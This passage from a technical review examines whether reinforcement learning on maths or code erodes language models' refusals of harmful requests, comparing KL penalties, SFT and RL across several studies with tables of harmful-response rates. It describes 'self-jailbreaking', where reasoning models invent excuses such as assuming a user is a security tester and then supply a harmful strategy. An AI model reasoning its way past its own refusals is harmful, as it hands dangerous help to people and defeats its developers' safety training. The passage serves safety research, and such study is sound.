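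Much of this disagreement comes from pooling the tasks. The two kinds of SFT produced divergences of about 800 to 1,250 on Countdown but only 3 to 48 on MMLU, even though they caused similar amounts of forgetting on both tasks. When the same 18 results are separated by task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each task has only six results, and much of the correlation comes from the large gap between GRPO and SFT. Still, within a task, the Princeton data fit the MIT claim much better than the pooled correlation suggests.

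KL predicts forgetting poorly in finer comparisons. On MMLU, Llama 1B diverged more under SFT than under Self-SFT (48.4 against 39.3) but forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6). KL values also aren't comparable across models and training setups. Qwen 1.5B lost 14 points at a divergence of 3.0 after Self-SFT on MMLU, while Llama 1B lost nothing at 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown. A developer therefore can't pick a single KL value and treat any model below it as safe.

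In a small experiment reported in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), the RL model had a larger KL divergence from the original model than the SFT model did, yet it retained more old skills. The RL run started from the SFT model, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

Both groups also measured KL only on prompts from the new task, as the KL penalty does. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, derive a bound for the prompts that matter. For a score between 0 and 1,

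|change in average score on the old task| ≤ √( KL(π₀ ‖ π) / 2 )

where π₀ is the model before the new training and KL is the average divergence of a whole response to the old task's prompts. If a model's divergence on harmful requests is 0.02 nats, its refusal rate can have changed by at most 10 percentage points. At 0.5 nats, the limit is 50 points. A small divergence on maths questions gives no such guarantee about refusals.

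*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measured the safety and helpfulness of models after further fine-tuning, and reports that both fell as the divergence per token from the starting model grew. This is some evidence that safety declines with drift, though it doesn't establish how much drift a maths run without a KL penalty would cause.

### Cases in which RL forgets

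Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies made RL look better than it is by training on tasks that models already knew from pretraining. They chose five recent tasks that combine images and text, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them one after another. With GRPO and no KL penalty, average accuracy fell from 59.3% right after each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With the penalty, it fell from 58.7% to 52.2%. The penalty appears to have helped at this size, but they found no consistent benefit across the three sizes they trained.

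Forgetting can also be severe after training on a single task. Kumar and colleagues ran 600 steps of RL on Qwen3-VL models and looked at each benchmark separately. In the worst case, a model trained on medical questions lost 67% of its original score on an object-counting test. Averages over the whole suite hid such losses, staying flat because unrelated scores improved in the same runs. The Princeton safety figures have the same weakness.

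Adding a KL penalty had mixed results. After the same medical training, InternVL3.5-1B's worst loss was 56.6% without the penalty and 25.6% with it, while Gemma 4 E2B's was 13.4% without it and 52.7% with it. Each figure comes from one run, so some of the variation may be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues got much better results by penalising changes in the model's output on sequences of random tokens, which kept the worst loss below 10% in every setting they tried. Restraining the model on inputs outside the training task seems to prevent more forgetting than restraining it on the task's own prompts.

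These are vision-language models, and Kumar and colleagues found much less forgetting in four text-only models. A text model learning maths is therefore closer to the Princeton runs than to these. But the results show that on-policy sampling is not always enough to prevent forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) similarly found that robot-control models forgot little only when on-policy RL was combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

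Some behaviours may also be easier to lose than others. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned instruct models on new documents and found the largest losses in maths, coding and instruction following, the skills that post-training had improved most. Post-training had raised Llama 3.1 8B's IFEval score from 15.6% to 85.3%, and fine-tuning on synthetic news lowered it to 68.1%. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.1 did not help, and the score fell to 64.9%. This was supervised training, which causes more forgetting than RL, but models also learn to refuse largely in post-training, so refusals could be similarly fragile.

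### From short runs to long ones

The Princeton runs were short. On IFEval, the largest training set, each run went through 13,000 prompts twice and sampled five responses per prompt each time, for a total of 130,000 responses. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B run sampled about 70 times as many. If the reported batch size counts prompts, the Princeton runs lasted roughly 190 to 310 steps. A loss of half a point over 200 steps would be hard to distinguish from noise, but at the same rate the loss would reach 5 points after 2,000 steps.

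How far each step moves the model also depends on the learning rate. Chen and colleagues used a fairly high rate of 0.0001 for their smaller models, and the MIT experiments used rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005. These short runs may have moved the models further than their length suggests. It would help to compare their measured divergence with that of a long reasoning run on the same prompts.

Drift need not keep growing at a steady rate, either. Lambert shows an OLMo-2-7B run of about a million responses with β at zero, and notes that the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated. That run started from a base model, and the curve covers only its training prompts, so it gives no information about refusals.

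Longer runs reveal losses that a short one could miss. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, followed individual questions during penalty-free GRPO and compared each one's current success rate with its best so far. For Qwen3-8B-Base on competition maths, the best rates averaged 28.2 points above the starting rates, but by the end the model had lost 17.5 of those points. Overall accuracy still rose by 10.7 points, so an ordinary training curve would not have shown that the model was also forgetting parts of the task it was training on.

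The changing stream of data that on-policy training creates contributed to the forgetting. Shen and colleagues saved the successful responses from RL runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings. On-policy sampling can thus protect a model from large jumps but also let it lose solutions it no longer samples.

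A KL penalty reduced these losses in some settings, but not reliably. It worked better on coding, where the starting model could already solve most problems at least occasionally, than on maths, where much of what the model forgot was learned during training, so the reference model never had it. The penalty is better suited to preserving refusals in a safety-tuned model, because the reference model already has them, but Shen and colleagues did not test refusals.

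The MIT and Princeton experiments also did not test RL on language models larger than 8 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues compared 3B, 7B and 14B models, but only with SFT, and found that the trade-off between learning and forgetting did not improve with size. The Princeton result is a reason to expect RL to cause less forgetting than SFT in a large safety-tuned model trained over thousands of steps, but it is not enough evidence to skip testing refusals during the run. ProRL, which trained for much longer, kept the KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model.

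## The Amazon and Duke test of harmful answers after maths and code training

The MIT and Princeton groups published no separate results for refusals. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), at Amazon Web Services and Duke University, tested responses to harmful requests directly in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They compared models before and after verifiable-reward RL on maths or code, and concluded that this kind of training preserves safety. They also gave a mathematical argument for why it should.

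The argument doesn't cover the prompts that matter most, and the average result doesn't show how the starting models differed. Harmful answers became less common only in a maths model with no safety tuning. They became slightly more common in every other RL run, including all three that started from instruct models.

### Safety drift as a covariance

Cho and colleagues divide the writing of a response into two steps. The model first picks a path, meaning a general way of responding to the prompt, and then writes the individual tokens. They assume that each path r has a fixed probability of success, g(r), and a fixed probability of being safe, s(r). RL can then change a model's safety only by changing how often the model takes each path. For a single prompt, the argument runs as follows:

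1. The KL-penalised objective has the familiar optimum, π★(r) = π₀(r) · w(r) / E₀[w]. Here w(r) = exp( g(r)/β ), and E₀ is the average over the paths that the reference model takes.
2. The average safety of this policy is E₀[s·w] / E₀[w].
3. By the definition of covariance, E₀[s·w] = E₀[s] · E₀[w] + Cov₀(s, w). Dividing by E₀[w] and subtracting the reference model's own safety, E₀[s], leaves: change in safety = Cov₀(s, w) / E₀[w].
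4. If safety and success are statistically independent under the reference model, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.
5. If they are not independent, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change to √χ², where χ² = E₀[ (π★/π₀ − 1)² ]. This is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy is from the reference.

The paper presents the formula in step 3 as an upper bound on the size of the change, but the proof establishes an equality, so the formula also gives the direction. Suppose the reference model refuses a request that is unsafe to carry out 80% of the time, and a training task always rewards complying and never rewards refusing, as could happen with the security tasks in TMax's dataset. At β = 1, the formula gives a 20-point fall in the optimal policy's refusal rate, to 60%. At β = 0.2, the rate falls to 3%.

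If the reward is unrelated to the behaviour, the same formula gives no change. A reference model that is polite in 60% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones will still be polite 60% of the time after optimal training on correctness.

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, and the difference matters when β is small. For example, three equally likely paths might succeed 40%, 50% and 60% of the time and be safe 50%, 100% and 50% of the time. Success and safety are then uncorrelated, and the reference model is safe 67% of the time. But with β at 0.001, the optimal policy almost always takes the path with the highest success rate, so its safety falls to 50%.

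Evolutionary biologists use a formula of the same form, the Price equation, in which a trait's average changes by its covariance with fitness divided by mean fitness. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to GRPO. In a toy policy consisting of a table of probabilities, the reward depended on an action's quality but not on a second trait. The second trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative, and the Price equation tracked both changes closely. A trait that no action displayed could not change. The covariance account therefore works well for behaviour that appears in the training responses, but refusals of harmful requests rarely appear in responses to maths questions.

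### What the theorem leaves out

The bound in step 5 is meant to limit the damage when independence fails, but it is often too loose to be useful. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, each path is either always right or always wrong, and β is close to zero. The optimal policy makes each correct path five times as likely and drops the wrong ones, so

χ² = 0.2 · (5 − 1)² + 0.8 · (0 − 1)² = 4

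The bound is √4, or 2. Safety is between 0 and 1, so it can never change by more than 1, and a bound of 2 excludes no possible change. For a reference success rate p, χ² is 1/p − 1 in this limit, so the bound is below 1 only when p is above 50%. When p is 90%, the bound is 0.33, which would still allow the model's safety to fall by 33 percentage points.

Other measures give tighter bounds in the 20% example. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1.61 nats, and the KL bound that Luo and colleagues used for forgetting, which holds in either direction, gives 0.90. The largest possible change is 0.80. Even a perfect bound would be weak here, because a policy that goes from 20% to 100% success has changed a lot on that prompt.

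A more serious problem is that the theorem treats each prompt separately. On a maths question, nearly every response is harmless, so the covariance is close to zero whatever the reward is. On a harmful request, Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed reward is zero outside the target task, which makes success independent of safety. But the training data contain no harmful requests, so neither the reward nor the penalty applies to them. Training can change the responses to these requests only through the weights that all prompts share, and the theorem can't predict that change because it leaves out the effect of one prompt on another.

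The theorem also requires a positive β, so the covariance formula doesn't apply to DAPO or the many later recipes without a KL term. Even with a penalty, the formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, but Cho and colleagues stopped their runs early.

### The experiment

Cho and colleagues studied six models trained with RL, all based on versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They trained three themselves and took the other three from public releases: two from SimpleRL-Zoo, and CodeR1, a model trained to write code. Of the six, three started from base models (Qwen2.5-7B once and Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice) and three from instruct models. For comparison, they tested OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, which other groups had made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by SFT on worked reasoning.

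The researchers gave each model 1,418 harmful prompts. Of these, 1,000 came from BeaverTails, a broad collection of adversarial requests. The rest came from four smaller sets: 178 requests for hate speech, 100 about physical dangers, 100 general harmful questions, and 40 on divisive topics such as immigration. Two automatic graders assessed each response. One scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4, and the other, the HarmBench classifier, labelled it as harmful or not.

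Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", as in the maths training, and the researchers used no system message. This is a reasonable way to look for side effects, since training changed the model's behaviour most in this format. However, people normally use an instruct model in a different chat format. When Cho and colleagues removed the phrase for one of their models, the harmfulness scores changed, so the absolute rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

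The rate of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1) across the six RL runs and rose by 24.75 points across the two SFT models. The average harmfulness score fell by 0.02 after RL and rose by 0.83 after SFT.

### Results by starting model

The paper also reports rates for each model and prompt set. Weighting each set by its number of prompts reproduces the pooled averages to within rounding, so the same calculation works for each run. All rates below are from HarmBench.

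| Starting model | Training | BeaverTails before (%) | BeaverTails after (%) | Change over all prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL on maths (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 62.6 | 52.6 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL on maths (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 26.1 | 28.2 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on code (CodeR1) | 14.3 | 14.9 | +0.6 |
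| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL on maths | 14.3 | 17.1 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RL on maths | 9.9 | 15.7 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 | +34.3 |

The two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B account for the entire average fall. That model had almost no guardrails to maintain, since it gave harmful responses to 63% of the BeaverTails prompts before RL. The average rose by 2.4 points in the other four runs, and by 2.3 points in the three that started from instruct models.

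The clearest increase is in the 32B instruct model, which went from 99 harmful responses to 157 on the 1,000 BeaverTails prompts. That is about four standard errors, too large to dismiss as sampling noise. Its total on the other four sets combined barely changed. The 7B instruct model's increase on BeaverTails after maths training is less than two standard errors and could be chance, and CodeR1's is smaller still. All of these increases are much smaller than those after SFT. But the 32B model was the most heavily safety-tuned of the group, and its harmful responses rose by more than half on the largest prompt set, which doesn't fit the conclusion that RL left safety unchanged.

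Cho and colleagues tested whether harmfulness had risen on average over all six runs, and report p-values of 0.97 for the score and 1.00 for the rate. In a one-sided test, a value near 1 means that average harmfulness fell, but it could still have risen in any single run. Here the large fall in an untuned model outweighs the rises in the safety-tuned ones, and a developer who starts from a safety-tuned model needs to know about those rises.

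The fall in harmful answers from the maths model is also hard to interpret. After REINFORCE++, the share of BeaverTails responses that HarmBench classified as harmful dropped by 39%, but the average harmfulness score dropped by only 5%, from 2.90 to 2.76. HarmBench's instructions don't count vague or very short responses as harmful, so the model may have learned to refuse some requests, or it may have given less usable answers. The two measures also differ for CodeR1, whose harmfulness score on BeaverTails fell from 1.45 to 1.20 while its rate of harmful responses stayed about the same. Both measures rose for the two instruct models that Cho and colleagues trained on maths.

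### How much the models learned

RL did far less damage than SFT to the 32B instruct model, but it also taught the model far less:

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Harmful on BeaverTails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 95.5 | 81.6 | 13.3 | 9.9 |
| RL | 95.6 | 82.2 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| OpenThinker (SFT) | 95.6 | 93.2 | 60.0 | 27.5 |
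| s1.1 (SFT) | 93.8 | 91.6 | 53.3 | 50.3 |

The RL model gained one question out of 30 on AIME. Training that changes a model so little in maths would be unlikely to change it much elsewhere, whichever algorithm it used. Shenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem in the MIT experiments by comparing RL and SFT at equal scores on the new task. The Amazon and Duke test has no RL model with OpenThinker's maths ability, so the table doesn't show how many harmful responses such a model would give.

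The 7B instruct model gained two AIME problems but lost a point on both GSM8K and MATH500. The large gains in maths came from the base models. For example, SimpleRL-Zoo's training raised Qwen2.5-7B from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH500. So the models that improved a lot with RL started with little safety training to lose.

The two SFT models also differ greatly. Both started from the same instruct model and learned competition maths, and OpenThinker did slightly better at it. Yet s1.1 gave nearly twice as many harmful responses on BeaverTails. This 23-point gap is about twice the gap between OpenThinker and the RL model. The choice of training examples evidently matters a great deal, and with only two SFT models, the average of 24.75 points depends heavily on which two the researchers picked.

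Cho and colleagues conclude that a verifiable reward is the key to preserving safety, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from other differences between the RL and SFT models. The RL models learned from their own responses, while the SFT models learned from text written by other models. The training questions and the amount of learning also differed. SFT on the same questions as the RL run would have been a fairer comparison.

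*RefusalGuard* (2026) supplies part of this missing evidence. In one experiment, SFT on GSM8K alone substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though by less than training on harmful examples did. SFT on ordinary maths can therefore weaken safety even without long reasoning traces from a stronger model. This makes it more likely that RL would still be safer than SFT in a matched comparison, but the models and tests are different, so we can't use this result to estimate the size of the gap.

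### The missing run at β = 0

The KL penalty was extremely weak, though Cho and colleagues describe the training as "KL-constrained". They set β to 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. At those values, a policy that moved 100 nats from the reference would lose 0.01 of reward for the 7B models or 0.1 for the 32B model, while a correct answer earned 1. The penalty could hardly have stopped the policy from learning whatever increased its reward.

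Even a penalty this small can discourage changes that earn no reward, because nothing else in the objective favours them. The researchers did not repeat any of the runs with β at zero, so it is unknown whether the penalty had this effect here. The results are compatible with at least three possibilities. The penalty may have made no difference, and on-policy sampling and short training may have kept the models close to where they started. The penalty may have prevented a larger rise in harmful responses. Or a stronger penalty might have prevented the rise that did occur in the 32B model.

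Comparing the two model sizes doesn't help to decide between these. The 32B run had a penalty ten times as strong as the 7B runs, yet it had the largest increase in harmful responses. But the runs differed in size, starting model and β, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Chen and colleagues at Princeton did isolate the penalty by comparing training with and without it, but they averaged the safety scores with scores for other abilities.

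The paper is also inconsistent about the training data. The main text and the table of maths scores give GSM8K as the dataset for the researchers' own runs, but the appendix lists the MATH training set. The difference matters because the 32B model already scored 95.5% on GSM8K's test questions. If it was trained on GSM8K, most of the questions may have taught it nothing, while it would have had more to learn from MATH.

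The paper is also inconsistent about which model the REINFORCE++ run started from. The list of models and the text give Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the table of maths scores puts the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The maths model is more likely, because the trained model scored 66.2% on GSM8K, close to the maths model's 65.6% and far below the instruct model's 91.4%. If the run had started from the instruct model, it would have raised the harmful-response rate on BeaverTails from 14.3% to 38.0% instead of lowering it from 62.6%, and the pooled result would change sign.

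### Later evidence

No later study repeats the Amazon and Duke experiment with a β = 0 run, but three studies from 2026 bear on its conclusion.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the RL-Zero versions of OLMo 3 7B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained with RL directly from its base model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the base model gave unsafe final answers 39.0% of the time and the version trained on maths 35.1%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the maths version did worse than the base model, with 39.2% unsafe answers against 35.4%. RL on maths therefore had no consistent effect on this base model's safety, which broadly agrees with the mixed results for base models in the Amazon and Duke data.

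Other training tasks had much larger effects. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 25.7% after RL on code and 10.3% after RL on instruction following, but 55.7% after RL on general tasks. The versions differ in both data and objectives, so Latif and colleagues don't attribute these changes to any one cause. Because the rates vary so much, a finding about maths may not hold for every kind of RL.

They also found that a model can give more unsafe answers without further training. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, and turning the reasoning on raised the unsafe rate on the combined benchmarks at all four sizes tested. For the 1.7B model, the rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8%, but the increase for the 8B model was not statistically significant. If RL makes a model reason at greater length, some of the change in its answers to harmful requests could come from the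 reasoning itself. Cho and colleagues asked models to think step by step both before and after training, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Cho and colleagues. They compared released reasoning models with instruct models and grouped them by training method. With a neutral system prompt, average toxicity was 17.7% for the instruct models, 31.4% for the GRPO group and 41.9% for the SFT group. The GRPO group also agreed with stereotypes 14.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the instruct models.

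These figures don't isolate the effect of RL. One of the three GRPO entries is Qwen3-4B with thinking mode on, which has the same weights as with thinking off. Another is DeepScaleR-1.5B, whose developers started from DeepSeek's distilled model rather than the instruct model that Kini and colleagues used as the baseline. Much of its drift seems to have come before RL. On the toxicity prompts with a neutral system prompt, Kini and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the instruct model of 346 nats for DeepScaleR and 357 for the distilled model. They compared safety on harmful requests only for distilled models, so the study can't confirm or refute the finding about refusals.

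The strongest evidence against the Amazon and Duke conclusion comes from Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made two versions of OLMo-2-1B from the same early checkpoint. One finished pretraining on 500 million tokens of web text, and the other on the same amount of safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Both then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards each refused nearly 90% of harmful requests.

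The researchers then used GRPO to teach both versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 59% in both. During this training, the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web-text version and by 6.1 points in the safety-text version. When they trained on Countdown arithmetic instead, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively. Each figure is the average of three seeds.

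This result is hard to reconcile with the covariance argument if that argument is meant to predict behaviour on untrained prompts. The reward depended only on arithmetic and the RL data contained no harmful requests, so the theorem's reasoning implies no change in refusals for either version. But both versions refused less often after training, and by different amounts, even though they had the same reward, almost the same initial refusal rate and almost the same final accuracy. The difference must come from how each network's weights connect arithmetic with refusals, which the theorem does not account for.

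These losses may be so much larger than those in the Amazon and Duke runs because Lu and colleagues' models had more to learn. To always answer a question correctly, a model that starts out right 1% of the time has to move at least 4.6 nats from its reference, while one that starts out right 95% of the time has to move only 0.05 nats. Lu and colleagues' models could barely do their task before training, whereas the instruct models that Cho and colleagues trained on maths could already solve most GSM8K problems.

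The size of these losses may not carry over to large models. The 1B checkpoint had seen only about 50 billion tokens, a small fraction of what developers now use, and its refusals may have been unusually fragile. Lu and colleagues also counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of the response. They found that a separate classifier almost always agreed with this method on the SFT and DPO models, but they don't report the same check after GRPO. A model that has just learned to output divisors might reply to a harmful request with a number, which would count as a lost refusal but wouldn't help anyone do harm.

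Every GRPO run in that study included the KL penalty, but the researchers don't give its coefficient. Their results show that a penalty measured on arithmetic prompts doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests. They don't show whether refusals would have fallen further without the penalty (β = 0), or whether a stronger penalty would have reduced the drop.

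## Self-jailbreaking: refusals lost after harmless training

Lu and colleagues' small models refused fewer harmful requests after training only on arithmetic. A refusal rate doesn't show whether such a model no longer recognises harmful requests or recognises them and answers anyway. Work from October 2025 and November 2026 suggests that models usually still recognise harmful requests and that refusal weakens separately. Most of this evidence comes from SFT, so it explains how harmless training can weaken refusals but can't show how much RL without a KL penalty weakens them.

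### Reasoning past a refusal

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before their final answer. Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that after training on harmless maths, science or code problems, models often use this reasoning to justify answering a harmful request. One model was asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. In its reasoning, it acknowledged the problem but then supposed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. It then supplied the strategy. In other cases, models treated the request as fiction or as a hypothetical, or cited possible benefits or legal exceptions. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the model produces the kind of excuse that a user might otherwise write to get round its refusals.

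Each model answered the 313 harmful prompts in the StrongREJECT benchmark and was allowed 500 tokens of reasoning. GPT-5 graded the final answers from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful. This standard is strict, since a mostly unhelpful answer with a single useful detail scores 2. But by the same standard, the ordinary chat models used for comparison gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%.

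GPT-5 also searched the reasoning for sentences that justified complying. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of the harmful answers had at least one such sentence in their reasoning. The rest had none, so self-jailbreaking accounts for only part of the lost refusals.

In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning had correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. The models also labelled 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT prompts as unsafe when asked directly. That second test is weak because every prompt in it is harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would get a perfect score.

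### Which of the models had a KL penalty

| Model | Starting model | Training | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (7B, 14B, 32B) | Qwen2.5-Instruct | SFT | No RL stage |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (Qwen 7B, Llama 8B) | Qwen and Llama 3.1 | SFT | No RL stage |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Phi-4-mini | SFT and RL | Not stated |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | Qwen3 | RL | Not stated |
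| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning 1.5B | DeepSeek's Qwen distill | RL after SFT | Yes, with reference resets |

Yong and Bach list the training methods but don't discuss KL penalties. The entry for Nemotron comes from ProRL, the recipe Nvidia used to train it. So none of the models is a confirmed case of RL without a KL penalty, and at least five of the nine had no RL.

Yong and Bach group Nemotron with the models trained only by RL. Its RL began from a distilled model, but they compare it with Qwen2.5-Instruct. Much of the damage probably came before RL. Latif and colleagues judged 55.2% of the answers from DeepSeek's 1.5B Qwen distill unsafe on AILuminate and 58.2% on SORRY-Bench. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the figures were 10.8% and 5.7%. These benchmarks differ from Yong and Bach's, so we can't subtract one set of rates from the other to find the effect of Nvidia's RL.

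UniReason is the most relevant model because its developers used RL alone, on about 47,000 maths problems. It self-jailbreaks despite having had no SFT on another model's reasoning. But Yong and Bach give its starting model only as "Qwen3", a family with both pretrained and chat versions. If the RL began from the pretrained version, there were few refusals to lose. The clearest losses are in the s1.1 models, which started as chat models and were then trained only with SFT. Cho and colleagues found far smaller increases in harmful answers after RL than after SFT, so the s1.1 rates are a poor guide to the effect of RL.

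### Greater compliance, lower perceived harmfulness

Yong and Bach studied the internal activations of s1.1-7B to see how its reasoning led to harmful answers. They gave the original Qwen chat model opposing instructions, such as always to help and always to decline, and used the average difference in its activations as a "compliance" direction. They derived a second direction, for perceived harmfulness, from instructions to classify every request as harmful or as harmless. They could then score s1.1-7B at any point in a response by how far its activations lay along each direction.

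At the end of a harmful prompt, before any reasoning, the compliance score was strongly positive for s1.1-7B and strongly negative for the original model. Maths and science training evidently made the model more inclined to comply from the start. In 102 hand-annotated cases, each self-jailbreaking sentence then raised compliance by an average of 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by an average of 2.9.

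To check that the sentence itself caused this, the researchers kept the preceding text and regenerated only that sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. The changes were then close to zero (−0.2 and +0.1). Pushing the activations back towards perceived harmfulness after a self-jailbreaking sentence also made the model refuse more often. The excuses can also affect models without reasoning training, since the original Qwen model complied too when the researchers added them to the harmful prompts.

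"Lower perceived harmfulness" refers to a fall during the reasoning, after an excuse, which occurred with both methods of calculating the direction. Whether s1.1-7B represented the prompts as harmful before it began to reason depended on which tokens the researchers used in the calculation.

### Adding fifty safety examples

A small amount of safety data prevented most of the loss of refusals. Yong and Bach added 50 examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 worked problems used to train s1.1, then trained the Qwen chat model again on the mixture. In STAR-1, the reasoning explains how a request breaks a usage policy and the answer declines it. The rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% for s1.1-7B, and maths and science scores held up. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts try to trick the model, the rate fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. With a Llama model, the same method reduced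 the StrongREJECT rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained an excuse, but the model refused anyway. Its compliance score had also fallen, which may be why the excuses no longer had much effect.

These were SFT runs. The equivalent in RL would be to include harmful requests among the training prompts and reward refusals. In Yong and Bach's comparison, a Llama model that another group had trained for safety with DAPO gave harmful answers to only 3.2% of the StrongREJECT prompts. DAPO normally has no KL term, so if that run followed the usual recipe, rewarding refusals was enough to keep harmful answers rare without a penalty for drift.

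### Which harmless data weaken refusals

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of the problem. The researchers used SFT to make 138 versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three of their datasets contained general instructions and answers (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), and the other two had narrower tasks, grade-school maths (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Most runs used LoRA for 200 steps on 1,600 examples, with three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. The researchers then measured how often each model complied with 288 harmful requests.

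Training on the instruction data weakened refusals in most LoRA runs, where a weakened refusal means a rise of at least 10 points in harmful compliance. Each dataset had 21 LoRA runs across the seven main models. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The median rise in harmful compliance was 22 points for both Alpaca and Dolly, and 15 for Code-Alpaca. Training all the weights weakened refusals more than LoRA did, and left models complying with 41% to 84% of the harmful requests.

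Training on GSM8K or MedQA mostly changed compliance with harmful requests by only a few percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, complied with 0.7% of them before maths training and 0.3% after it. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose from 1.0% to between 24% and 36% after GSM8K, depending on the seed. Training the same model on MedQA did not weaken its refusals. Lu and colleagues also saw large losses in refusals after arithmetic training in another OLMo 2 model, but it was much smaller, had different safety training and was trained with RL. Two cases are too few to attribute the losses to the model family.

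Training on maths data can also make models less safe. *RefusalGuard* reported that SFT on GSM8K substantially reduced the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model whose refusals held up here. The s1.1 models lost most of their refusals after only 1,000 maths and science examples, probably because those examples taught them to reason at length before every answer, a behaviour that carries over to harmful requests. GSM8K solutions, by contrast, are short. RL for reasoning also encourages long chains of thought, so GSM8K may be a poor stand-in for it even apart from the difference between SFT and RL.

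### Recognition without refusal

Cao and colleagues tested recognition more carefully than Yong and Bach by including harmless requests. On each original chat model, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it to the fine-tuned versions without retraining it, to test whether the information was still stored in the same form and not just present somewhere in the model.

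They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, which comes just before the model's answer.

| | Refusals kept | Refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Separation left at the end of the request | 101% | 103% |
| Separation left just before the answer | 87% | 38% |

These are medians, as percentages of the original model's separation. At the end of the request, the frozen probe worked almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and those the model went on to answer had moved furthest. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained at this point (a rank correlation of −0.87). Consistent with this, OLMo-2-13B kept only 20% to 23% of the separation after training on GSM8K.

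The probes perform less well on requests from new sources. In the versions with weakened refusals, 84% of the separation survived at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it, and the study doesn't establish that the change before the answer causes the loss of refusals. Still, the study makes simple forgetting an unlikely explanation. The link between recognising harm and refusing seems to weaken instead.

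This link can weaken quickly. In one set of runs that ended with weakened refusals, the separation before the answer had fallen to 50% after 25 of the 200 steps, and harmful compliance had risen by 9 points. By the end of training, the separation was 45% and harmful compliance had risen by 22 points in total. A developer could run the same probe during training as an early warning, without generating and grading any answers.

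### What an average KL can miss

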